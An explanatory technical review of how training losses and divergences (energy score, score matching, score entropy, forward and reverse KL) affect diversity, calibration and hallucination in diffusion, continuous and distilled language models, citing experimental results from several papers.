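CALM uses compute somewhat more efficiently than a Transformer because it handles four tokens at a time. When each vector stood for a single token, CALM did worse than a Transformer and needed more compute, so these results give no evidence that the energy score is a better loss than cross-entropy. The energy score did best among the losses tested for continuous outputs. With the same backbone, it ended with a higher BrierLM than flow matching, and both did clearly better than a diffusion loss.

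The strict-propriety condition also mattered in practice. In smaller experiments, BrierLM was 4.70 at α = 1 and 4.30 at α = 1.75, but 0 at α = 2. Training also failed at α = 0.75, but because of exploding gradients.

"Continuous Autoregressive Language Models" compared the diversity of a CALM model and a Transformer with nearly equal BrierLM. As sampling from both models was made more cautious, it measured how often a sample matched the true text and how often two samples matched each other. The two models traced almost the same curve, so at equal accuracy CALM's short continuations were about as varied as the Transformer's. The paper did not measure hallucination, or calibration separately from the overall score.

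### Squared error on tokens and on vectors

A continuous language flow starts with random vectors, one for each position in the text, and moves them in small steps until each lies near the vector of a token. At every step, a network predicts token probabilities for each position and uses them to form a weighted average of the token vectors, which sets the direction of the next move. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, a paper from November 2026, compared three ways to train this network further:

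- cross-entropy on the true token;
- squared error between the averaged vector and the true token's vector;
- the Brier score on the token probabilities.

Squared error on vectors, like the energy score at α = 2, can't distinguish between different token probabilities that produce the same average vector. This weakness matters less in a flow, because a flow uses only the average at each step and gets its randomness from the starting noise.

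All the models started from the same checkpoint, had about 171 million parameters and trained on about 614 million more tokens of web text. The results below are averages over three runs with the token vectors frozen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, and is lower for more predictable text. Generative perplexity is the perplexity of the model's own outputs, computed with GPT-2 Large, an older model.

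| Loss | Generative perplexity | Repeated four-token sequences | Bound on perplexity for human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.6 | 5.1% | 38.4 |
| Squared error on vectors | 43.7 | 6.6% | 40.4 |
| Brier | 34.9 | 9.8% | 41.6 |

The models' ranking by generative perplexity is the reverse of their ranking on human text. Repetition also improves generative perplexity, and the Brier model repeated itself almost twice as often as the cross-entropy model. This fits the Brier score's weak penalty for leaving out rare outcomes.

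The Brier model does worse than the cross-entropy model when their generative perplexities are matched by temperature, but about equally well when they are matched by the number of generation steps. Raising the Brier model's temperature to 1.1 brought its perplexity to 53.4, about the same as the cross-entropy model's, but 12.7% of its four-token sequences were then repeats. With 128 steps the Brier model had a perplexity of 45.8 and 6.6% repeats, and with 512 steps the cross-entropy model had 46.5 and 6.7%. By this comparison, Brier training mostly reached a similar trade-off between perplexity and repetition in fewer steps. On a dataset of much shorter texts, the Brier model again had the lowest generative perplexity (80.1, against 89.9 for cross-entropy), and repeats were below 0.3% for every model. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether any of the text was true.

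### Score matching can miss the balance between modes

Multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm, so score matching can train a model without knowing the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1. The method minimises the Fisher divergence,

F(p, q) = ½ ∫ p(x) ‖∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)‖² dx.

The gradient of log p is unknown, but integration by parts removes it. In one dimension, if s is the slope of log q and s′ is the slope of s, the divergence is the average of ½s² + s′ over the data, plus a constant. We can estimate that average from samples of p.

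The price is that the divergence can miss how much probability each part of the distribution has. Take two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres 10 apart. The target p gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model q gives them 0.5 each. The forward KL is close to

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

Near the left centre, p is 0.9 times a Gaussian and q is 0.5 times the same Gaussian. Taking the logarithm turns these factors into added constants, whose gradient is zero, so log p and log q have the same gradient there. The gradients differ only in the valley halfway between the centres, where p has a density of about 0.0000015, so the Fisher divergence is about 0.000005.

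Researchers call this the blindness of score matching. Zhang, Barber and colleagues prove in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022) that the divergence can be exactly zero even when the weights are wrong, if the regions are completely disconnected. They also trained a neural network on four well-separated Gaussians with weights from 0.1 to 0.4. With ordinary score matching, the forward KL from the target was 3.52. The KL fell to 0.17 when they mixed a broad Gaussian into the data to bridge the gaps and subtracted that Gaussian after training.

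### What noise repairs

Diffusion models, which include many image generators, deal with the problem by adding noise to the data at many levels and learning the gradient at each one. Let p_v and q_v be the two distributions after adding Gaussian noise of variance v. As v grows, the forward KL between them falls at a rate equal to their Fisher divergence, so

KL(p‖q) = ∫ F(p_v, q_v) dv, over all v from 0 upwards.

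In the example, including all noise levels recovers the full 0.37 nats. Noise with a standard deviation below 1 contributes less than 0.001 nats, while about half the total comes from noise with a standard deviation above 5, which blurs the two Gaussians together. The training loss can therefore penalize wrong weights if it emphasizes high noise enough. Generation also starts from high noise, and the Gaussian a sample ends up in is largely decided while the gradients still depend on the Gaussians' weights.

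At low noise, the gradients still carry almost no information about the relative weights of the modes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method that gradually reduces the noise to zero during training becomes insensitive to these weights again near the end. Training at all noise levels doesn't fully solve this if someone wants to use the density itself, for example to combine two models. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) studies networks that output an unnormalised density for each noise level. Score matching fits each of these densities through its gradients, so the low-noise density can have the wrong balance between modes.

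OuYang and colleagues add a loss that trains the model to classify which noise level a sample came from. The correct classification depends on the heights of the densities as well as their slopes. In their illustration, changing one mode's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 left the low-noise gradients almost unchanged but clearly changed the classification probabilities. They prove that the combined loss is lowest only at the true densities. This matters for calibration because a model trained by score matching alone could generate outputs in the right proportions while its low-noise density poorly estimates how likely each one is.

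### Score entropy

Text has no gradients of this kind because tokens are discrete. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023) uses ratios of probabilities instead. Its method gradually corrupts a text by masking its tokens or replacing them at random. To reverse this, the model has to estimate how likely the current text is compared with every text that differs from it in one token. These ratios, like gradients, don't depend on the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

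If the true ratio is r and the model's estimate is s, the score entropy for this pair is

r log(r/s) − r + s.

This penalty is zero only at s = r, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. An earlier method used half the squared error, which is only 0.125 when r is 0.5 and s is 0. Lou and colleagues report that such weak penalties for zero or negative ratios made training diverge. The true ratio is unknown, but they prove that the loss has the same optimum when the true ratio is replaced by the ratio given the original text, which can be computed from the corruption rule.

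Without noise, probability ratios between texts that differ by one token would have the same limitation as gradients. Suppose a two-token text is always either "New York" or "San Diego". Changing one into the other a token at a time means passing through "New Diego" or "San York", which never occur, so the ratios can't determine how common each city is. When both tokens are masked, the model has to learn how often the first one is "New", which is also how often the text is "New York".

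### Why the likelihood comes back

Lou and colleagues also prove that score entropy, summed over all noise levels with the right weights, is an upper bound on −log q of the original text, apart from a small term for the fully corrupted end. Averaging over the data gives an upper bound on cross-entropy. Haxholli, Gurbuz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, prove a corresponding bound on the forward KL. It is exact if generation starts from the right noise distribution and the model's ratios are those of the distributions that its own generation process passes through. A network can output ratios that don't meet this second condition, and the bound is then no longer exact.

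The bound is easier to see for masked diffusion, where a model learns to fill in masked tokens with ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose generation fills in one token at a time in a random order. The text's probability can depend on the order, and q is the average over orders. The training loss averages the negative log of each order's probability, which is at least −log q, with equality when every order gives the text the same probability. If a two-token text has probability 0.4 in one order and 0.1 in the other, then q is 0.25 and −log q is 1.39 nats, but the loss is 1.61 nats.

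In experiments by Haxholli and colleagues, training with cross-entropy instead of score entropy reduced perplexity by up to 10% and made each training step 15% faster. They tested masking, random replacement and a combination of the two.

Text diffusion has the same target as ordinary pretraining, and it similarly penalizes giving real text too little probability more than giving implausible text too much. A diffusion model therefore has the same incentive to guess someone's birthday when it wasn't in the training data.

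Generation can add errors that this loss doesn't cover. To save time, many diffusion models fill in several tokens at once and choose each independently. If "New York" and "San Diego" are equally likely, filling in both tokens together produces "New Diego" or "San York" half the time. Many models also fill in the tokens they are most confident about first, so their output distribution isn't quite the one that the training loss bounds.

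### Do text diffusion models hallucinate more?

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with autoregressive models, which write from left to right. LLaDA-8B is similar in architecture and size to LLaMA-3-8B. Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights and was trained further as a diffusion model, so the two should contain much the same factual knowledge. All four are base models. They answered 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, wrote long answers to 250 prompts, and described 2,000 medicines and species that don't exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched human graders' 88% of the time.

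| Result | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: refused | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Short questions: wrong, when answered | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Long answers: claims supported | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented items treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on every row except refusals. The gap is much smaller for Dream and Qwen, the better-matched pair, and it reverses if we count false answers as a share of all the short questions. Dream gave false answers to about two-thirds of them and Qwen to about 73%, because Dream refused more often.

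Some of these errors have little to do with facts. Guo and Tan had annotators label 200 of the diffusion models' hallucinated outputs. Incomplete denoising left nonsense in 60% of LLaDA's outputs and 44% of Dream's. The text jumped to an unrelated topic, such as a coding tutorial, in 38% of LLaDA's and 58% of Dream's. Long answers used blocks of 1,024 tokens, which were longer than any the models had trained on. The models also can't revise a token once they have filled it in, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the text. One wouldn't expect these failures from forward KL alone.

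Later training can affect hallucination more than the type of model does. Among instruction-tuned models, the diffusion model LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of the invented items as real, compared with 80% for the autoregressive model it started from. But 71% of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals used one of two stock phrases, so it may simply have learned to refuse more readily.

### Separating decoding from training

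Changing only the decoding is the cleanest test, because the weights stay the same. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) did this with models that describe images, and measured the share of objects mentioned in 500 captions that weren't in the picture. For a model called Dimple, the share was 19.59% with diffusion decoding and 16.23% when it wrote from left to right, one token at a time. For LaViDa-LLaDA, the figures were 18.43% and 17.50%. The share of captions with language errors, excluding cut-off captions, fell much more, from 13.8% to 2.0% for Dimple and from 3.0% to 1.2% for LaViDa-LLaDA.

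Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that decoding order mainly affects fluency and that hallucination reflects how well a model ties its words to the image. That seems right for LaViDa-LLaDA, but decoding may matter more for Dimple than they suggest. LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model with the same training data as Dimple, had a hallucination rate of 14.50%. Switching Dimple to left-to-right decoding closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models. The remaining third could come from the loss or from other differences between them.

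The rates also varied more among diffusion models than between decoding methods. Dream-VL had the lowest rate of any model tested, at 11.69%, compared with 12.63% for the best autoregressive model, so diffusion training doesn't rule out a low rate. Dream-VL's captions were somewhat shorter, and its language model and training data were different from Dimple's.

The effect of the loss alone is still unclear. LLaDA and LLaMA-3 trained on different data, and Dream had extra training that may have changed what it knew as well as how it wrote. Isolating the loss would require training models from scratch on the same data and decoding them in the same order. The effect of scale is also unclear. The base models in Guo and Tan's main comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither study tested one kind of diffusion model at several sizes.

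Neither study compared calibration. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that two diffusion models filled in the names of hallucinated objects with lower confidence than those of real ones, and 22 to 26 steps later out of 128. These differences help distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones, but don't show whether the models are right 70% of the time when they are 70% confident. Neither study measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied, and Guo and Tan used a temperature of zero, which removed random variation. The diversity results for CALM and the language flows come from other models and data, with no check on facts, so they can't show whether the tradeoff between hallucination and variety differs between diffusion and autoregressive models.

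## What happens in distillation when only the divergence changes?

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which a corpus can't do. Researchers can therefore calculate both KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. They can switch between the two while keeping the same target, student and prompts, which makes distillation the cleanest test of how the divergence affects a model.

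In these tests, forward KL leaves the student with more entropy than reverse KL does. The effect on the variety of whole answers is smaller and less consistent. None of the studies below measured hallucination or calibration.

### Who writes the training text

Either the teacher or the student can generate the text on which they are compared, but defining the divergence over whole answers determines which one does. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, forward KL over answers is the sum of the token-level forward KLs, averaged over text the teacher generates, while reverse KL over answers is the sum of the token-level reverse KLs, averaged over text the student generates.

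Common practice follows these pairings. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers approximates forward KL on teacher text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities at each position, and the loss is usually reverse KL. Training on its own answers teaches the student to continue its own text, which pretraining does not do.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that these pairings aren't required at the token level. The two models' next-token probabilities can be compared in either direction on text from either source, which gives four combinations. If students lose variety in on-policy distillation, the cause could be the divergence or the source of the text, and distinguishing them requires comparing all four combinations.

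### The four-way comparison

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, trained all four combinations with three teachers. The student was always Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the teachers were instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the twelve runs lasted 800 steps, with 32 mathematics problems per step, and computed the KL over the full vocabulary. Zucchet and Linderman then measured the student's average entropy per token as it answered problems from MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

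Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text gave somewhat higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, and the on-policy text slightly counteracts it. The teacher's size barely mattered, though the three teachers were distilled from the same larger models and had almost the same entropy.

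A student's entropy could also change because the student starts writing different text, so Zucchet and Linderman also measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher answers. The two divergences again moved it in opposite directions. They ran each combination only once, but Zhao and colleagues had already found the same ordering with the two larger teachers, in training curves averaged over three runs.

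### Why forward KL raises entropy

The slope formula from the section on cross-entropy also applies to next-token probabilities. A student can sharpen these in every context at once by scaling up the weights of its last layer, and the average forward KL then changes at a rate equal to its cross-entropy minus its entropy. At an optimum that rate must be zero, so, averaged over the training contexts,

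entropy of q = cross-entropy = entropy of p + KL(p‖q).

Under forward KL, the student ends up with more entropy than the teacher, and the difference is exactly the divergence that remains after training. For example, the first section's small model had to give Callisto and Titan the same probability. Its best fit under forward KL, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), has an entropy of 1.17 nats, which is the data's entropy of 1.03 plus the remaining divergence of 0.14. Its best fit under reverse KL, the dropping model, has an entropy of 0.66 nats.

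The identity also covers pretraining, with the corpus as the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman checked it on the OLMo 2 and Pythia model families and found that the average entropy on the pretraining text was very close to the loss. The drift that Cao and colleagues found in long outputs is consistent with this, because the identity applies to contexts taken from the training text, whereas the drift appears when a model continues its own writing.

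There is no such identity for reverse KL, which we can write as

KL(q‖p) = −Σ qⱼ log pⱼ − entropy of q.

The first term, the reverse cross-entropy that MixCE also uses, favours the teacher's most likely token, while the second favours spreading probability across tokens. To test which has more effect, Zucchet and Linderman trained a one-layer model to imitate a teacher with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Reverse KL usually left the student with less entropy than the teacher. But if the student had too many contexts to learn, or the teacher's probabilities were too even, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly even, the first term hardly varies, so the second dominates. They did not see this reversal in the average entropy of their language models.

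When the student nearly matches the teacher, forward and reverse KL have almost the same gradient, so the choice between them stops mattering. This requires the student's probability for every token, however rare, to be within a small percentage of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of one in a million, the student gives it one in a thousand, and both put the rest on a single other token. The forward KL is 0.001 nats and the reverse KL is 0.006, so training can look finished under forward KL when reverse KL would still correct the student.

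### How reverse KL produces overconfidence

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, trace the loss of entropy to one part of the gradient. Take the token that comes next in the training text and call its probabilities p₁ and q₁. Reverse KL splits into two parts:

- the reverse KL between the two models' probabilities for this token against all others combined;
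- (1 − q₁) times the reverse KL among the other tokens, after rescaling them to sum to 1.

The student can shrink the second part by raising q₁ without learning anything about the other tokens. In forward KL the corresponding weight is 1 − p₁, which the student can't change.

For example, suppose the teacher's probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the student has the first token right but the other two swapped, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Forward and reverse KL are both 0.220 nats. If the student can't undo the swap but raises the first token to 0.7 and shrinks the others in proportion, reverse KL falls to 0.186 while forward KL rises to 0.242. Under this constraint, reverse KL is lowest when the student gives the first token a probability of 0.72, compared with the teacher's 0.6.

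In a test on instruction following, students trained with reverse KL were more confident than their teacher. Their average confidence was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for students trained with forward KL. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.755 with forward KL. A second diversity measure, based on the overlap between outputs, was almost the same for both.

The proposed remedy replaces the factor 1 − q₁ with a constant. The teacher's distribution remains the exact optimum, so the change affects only how the student differs from the teacher when it can't match it exactly. Average overlap with reference answers improved for all three teacher–student pairs in the main comparison, for example from 26.7 to 27.1 for a Llama student with a billion parameters. The share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.601 to 0.622, closing only about a seventh of the gap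 to forward KL.

### Do both directions reach the same answer?

The usual illustration of the two KLs fits a single bell curve to data with several peaks. Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve across all the peaks, while minimizing reverse KL fits it to one, which is why people call reverse KL "mode-seeking". *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference depends on the bell curve having only one peak. A language model, by contrast, can in principle give its tokens any set of probabilities.

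They compare how each loss pushes on a token's logit. The gradients are

- forward KL: qⱼ − pⱼ;
- reverse KL: qⱼ [log(qⱼ/pⱼ) − KL(q‖p)].

The forward gradient is zero for every token only if q = p. The reverse gradient is zero for every token only if qⱼ/pⱼ is the same for all of them, which also means q = p because both distributions sum to 1. In toy experiments, Wu and colleagues found that training with either loss matched the teacher's distribution after 200 to 250 passes through the data. They attribute the differences between the two losses' results to early stopping, since real runs often stop after 10 or 20 passes.

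The proof is correct, but it assumes that the student can adjust its probabilities in each context separately. A real student uses the same weights in every context, so an improvement in one can make another worse. Training can therefore stop at a point where the gradients from different contexts cancel, even though none of them is zero. In Zucchet and Linderman's one-layer model, the two losses lead to almost the same entropy when there are few contexts, but the entropies can still differ after 40,000 steps when there are more contexts than the student can fit. Longer training removes the difference only if the student has enough capacity to match its teacher.

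There is also an apparent conflict over unlikely tokens. Wu and colleagues found that reverse KL fits them first, whereas Luong and colleagues say it neglects them. The gradients suggest that each is describing a different error. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the pushes on one token's logit are:

| Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
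|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.299 upwards | 0.006 upwards |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.299 downwards | 1.27 downwards |

Reverse KL quickly removes probability from tokens that the teacher almost excludes, but very slowly restores it to alternatives that the student has lost. At the token level, mode-seeking therefore appears as sharper distributions in students that don't fully match their teacher, even when those students can represent more than one peak.

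Lower token entropy does not necessarily make whole answers much less varied. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the diversity of sets of five answers from a 1.1-billion-parameter student. The average rating was 5.23 out of 10 for forward KL and 5.30 for reverse KL. They took their training data from the same collection of instructions as Luong and colleagues, so the evidence on diversity in this kind of task is mixed.

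### What the student gains and loses

In mathematics, reverse KL tends to improve single answers more than repeated attempts. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results on MATH500 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and the 4-billion-parameter teacher, after training on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy is the average over three sampled answers per problem.

| Text written by | Divergence | Accuracy | Pass@3 | Average answer length (tokens) |
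|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 42.1% | 57.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7,951 |

The source of the text affected accuracy more than the divergence did, whereas the divergence had the larger effect on entropy. Across four tests and both teachers, reverse KL raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average after this long training, while pass@k fell by about 1.4 points. Students trained with reverse KL also tended to write until they reached the 8,192-token limit. Some forward-KL students wrote very long answers too, so length is a less reliable sign of the divergence than entropy is.

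The difference can matter more in later training. When Zhao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the student from the second row of the table fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while the student from the first row rose from about 40% to 45%. A student with little entropy tries fewer different solutions, so reinforcement learning has fewer to select from.

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using reverse KL on the student's own text. On problems from a mathematics competition, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, but only 6.8% of the student's did. High-entropy tokens often occur where a solution could reasonably continue in several ways.

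Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, which applies to roughly 15–20% of tokens. The student then kept many more high-entropy tokens. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the gains over ordinary on-policy distillation were:

| Student | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain in pass@8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 | 1.4 |
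| 1.7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 1.8 | 5.1 |

Some of the tests are small. The largest gain in pass@8, from 26.7% to 36.7%, is a difference of three problems out of 30.

Two simpler changes helped less than the remedy. Using only forward KL on the student's text raised pass@8 relative to reverse KL on two of four tests and lowered it on the other two. An entropy bonus kept the student's entropy about as high as the remedy did, but the student matched the teacher less closely at uncertain points and had a lower or equal pass@8 on all four tests. The student benefits from having the teacher's alternatives, which entropy alone doesn't supply.

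Developers can also limit the collapse without changing the divergence. Zhao and colleagues started reverse-KL training on short texts and lengthened them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, this raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 40.0% and shortened the average answer from 8,185 tokens to 2,688.

The choice of divergence becomes riskier when the teacher is made from the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as a successful solution. This information makes the teacher more certain. The student learns to match it, and the next teacher, copied from that student, is more certain still. Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL made entropy collapse in this setting. Using a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL, together with a teacher that changed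 slowly, prevented the collapse.

### Matching the teacher is not the same as being right

A student that matched its teacher exactly would also copy the teacher's false statements. When the match is imperfect, forward KL can leave extra probability on wrong tokens. Zucchet and Linderman's results on mathematics are consistent with this. When they sampled at a temperature of 1, forward KL made the student less accurate than before distillation, while reverse KL made it slightly more accurate. At a temperature of 0.6, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the 42.9% from before distillation. Much of the apparent damage from forward KL may therefore come from sampling unlikely tokens, which a lower temperature largely prevents.

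The teacher's guidance can also fail because of the text the teacher is scoring. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters on 904 problems that it often got wrong. The student's KL to its teacher kept falling, but accuracy on a separate competition test fell in all five main configurations, and changing the direction of the KL did not help. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, and accuracy changed by 0, −6.7 and −20 points in three repeats of one configuration.

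Their explanation is that the teacher receives the student's mistaken steps as input and gives probabilities for what should follow them. The student may then learn to continue an error as the teacher would, without learning to avoid it. A fault in the training code is unlikely, because the same code raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

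## Does replacing reverse KL keep answers diverse after preference tuning and reinforcement learning?

Moving from reverse KL towards forward KL usually preserves more variety, but often makes a single answer somewhat less accurate. However, most of the experiments changed something else along with the divergence, and a strong reverse-KL penalty can preserve almost as much variety.

### How much variety tuning removes

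In 2023, when most tuning relied on people's preferences, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models' outputs much less varied than fine-tuning on demonstrations did. Wang and colleagues cite another 2023 finding that models tuned with human feedback express a limited range of political views.

Verifiable rewards made the loss of diversity easier to measure, because researchers could compare pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, before and after training. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that base models could already solve the problems that tuned models solve, if given enough attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised pass@1 from 55.3% to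 70.0%. But the original model had overtaken the tuned one by 16 attempts, and with 256 attempts it solved 86.5% of the problems, while the tuned model solved 81.0%.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a larger drop in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write SQL database queries. On Spider, a test with different databases from the training data, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 71.0% to 73.0% but lowered pass@16 from 93.2% to 80.6%. In mathematics, however, GRPO raised the average pass@k of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.4% to 67.7%, though pass@k fell on the two hardest tests.

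### The case against reverse KL

When the penalty strength β is small, the distribution that training targets is close to the reference model with its wrong answers removed. A model that matched this target would lose no correct answers, so Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence used to approach it.

Reverse KL only lightly penalises a model for dropping an answer. Once an answer becomes rare, the model seldom samples it, so the answer seldom receives the reward that would make it more likely again. As β shrinks, the reward dominates the gradient and the KL term does less to preserve variety.

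*The Choice of Divergence* makes a similar argument about forgetting. It argues that reverse KL narrows the model, and that training without any divergence penalty does nothing to stop the model from losing skills it already had. Both papers recommend divergences that penalise omissions more heavily than reverse KL does.

This argument applies only when training stops before the model reaches the target. Other researchers blame the target itself, and the next section covers their argument.

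### Other penalties in preference tuning

In an early test, called f-DPO, Wang and colleagues replaced DPO's reverse-KL penalty with others. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 responses to each test prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses overlap. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model favours the answer people preferred, so guessing would score about 50%.

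| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 15.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 15.9% |
| Halfway between the two KLs | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 20.6% |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 21.0% |

Forward KL gave the most variety, but its accuracy was only a little better than guessing. The Jensen–Shannon penalty reduced accuracy very little, but it added almost no variety. A second experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write film reviews with a chosen sentiment. Reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest.

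The model, the data and the loss on choices stayed the same, but changing the penalty also changes the target and what β means. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model must predict that people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which requires a gap of 1 between the implied rewards. Under reverse KL, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must change by a factor of about 22,000 from the reference model. Under forward KL, the model can reach the same gap by cutting only the rejected answer's probability, to an eleventh of its value in the reference model. The forward-KL model may therefore be more varied partly because it has moved less from the reference. A fairer comparison would match the models on accuracy or on their distance from the reference.

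### A dial between the two KLs

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the target fixed and vary only how the model approaches it. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that approach forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. The target p is the reference model without its wrong answers. The model q samples answers, and each answer y receives the pseudo-reward

R(y) = [(p(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α).

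In practice they drop the division by 1 − α and cap the result at 10. A wrong answer has p = 0, so it always gets −1. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.25 under the target but only 0.01 under the model. Its pseudo-reward is 24 at α = 0, which the cap reduces to 10. It is 4 at α = 0.5 and 0.003 at α = 0.999, about the same as for any other correct answer. Training near reverse KL therefore only separates right answers from wrong ones, while training near forward KL also gives a large extra reward to correct answers that have become too rare.

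They also prove that the divergence splits into a penalty for probability on wrong answers and a penalty for wrong proportions among the correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first penalty grows without limit while the second stays finite. With the earlier three-answer target, (0, 0.75, 0.25), a model that gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) is often wrong but keeps both correct answers in proportion. A second model, (0.05, 0.94, 0.01), is rarely wrong but has nearly lost the third answer. The first model has the lower divergence at α = 0 (0.22 and 0.64), the two are almost equal at α = 0.5 (0.42 and 0.44), and the second has the lower divergence at α = 0.9 (2.02 and 0.75).

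The experiment used the Lean prover and about 10,000 problems, including 200 held out for testing. In the table, premise entropy measures the variety of existing theorems used in the model's proofs.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
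| GRPO favouring unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

The α-DPG rows give good evidence that the divergence matters, because they share a target. Moving from α = 0.999 to α = 0.25 raised pass@256 by 7 points and lowered pass@1 by almost 10. At α = 0.999, the model failed in all 256 attempts on 16 problems that the reference model had solved at least once, and it solved 6 that the reference model had not. At α = 0.25, those counts were 3 and 7.

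Small differences in the table mean little, since each problem counts for half a percentage point. Scores also vary a good deal between neighbouring settings. Pass@256 was 86.0% at α = 0.96, 81.5% at 0.97 and 83.5% at 0.98.

The comparison with GRPO gives weaker evidence against reverse KL. Plain GRPO had β = 0, so it wasn't minimising reverse KL to the filtered target. When Kruszewski and colleagues added a strong reverse-KL penalty, pass@256 rose to 87.0%, only three problems below the best α-DPG model, and premise entropy was slightly higher than that model's. Pass@1 was 1.3 points lower. The GRPO variant that favours correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability did about as well as α-DPG with α = 0.9, without replacing the divergence.

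None of these models was near its theoretical optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. Even on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the optimum would be right more than 99% of the time, whereas the trained model's pass@1 was 60.7%. A strong penalty may therefore preserve variety mainly by making the model move away from its starting point more slowly.

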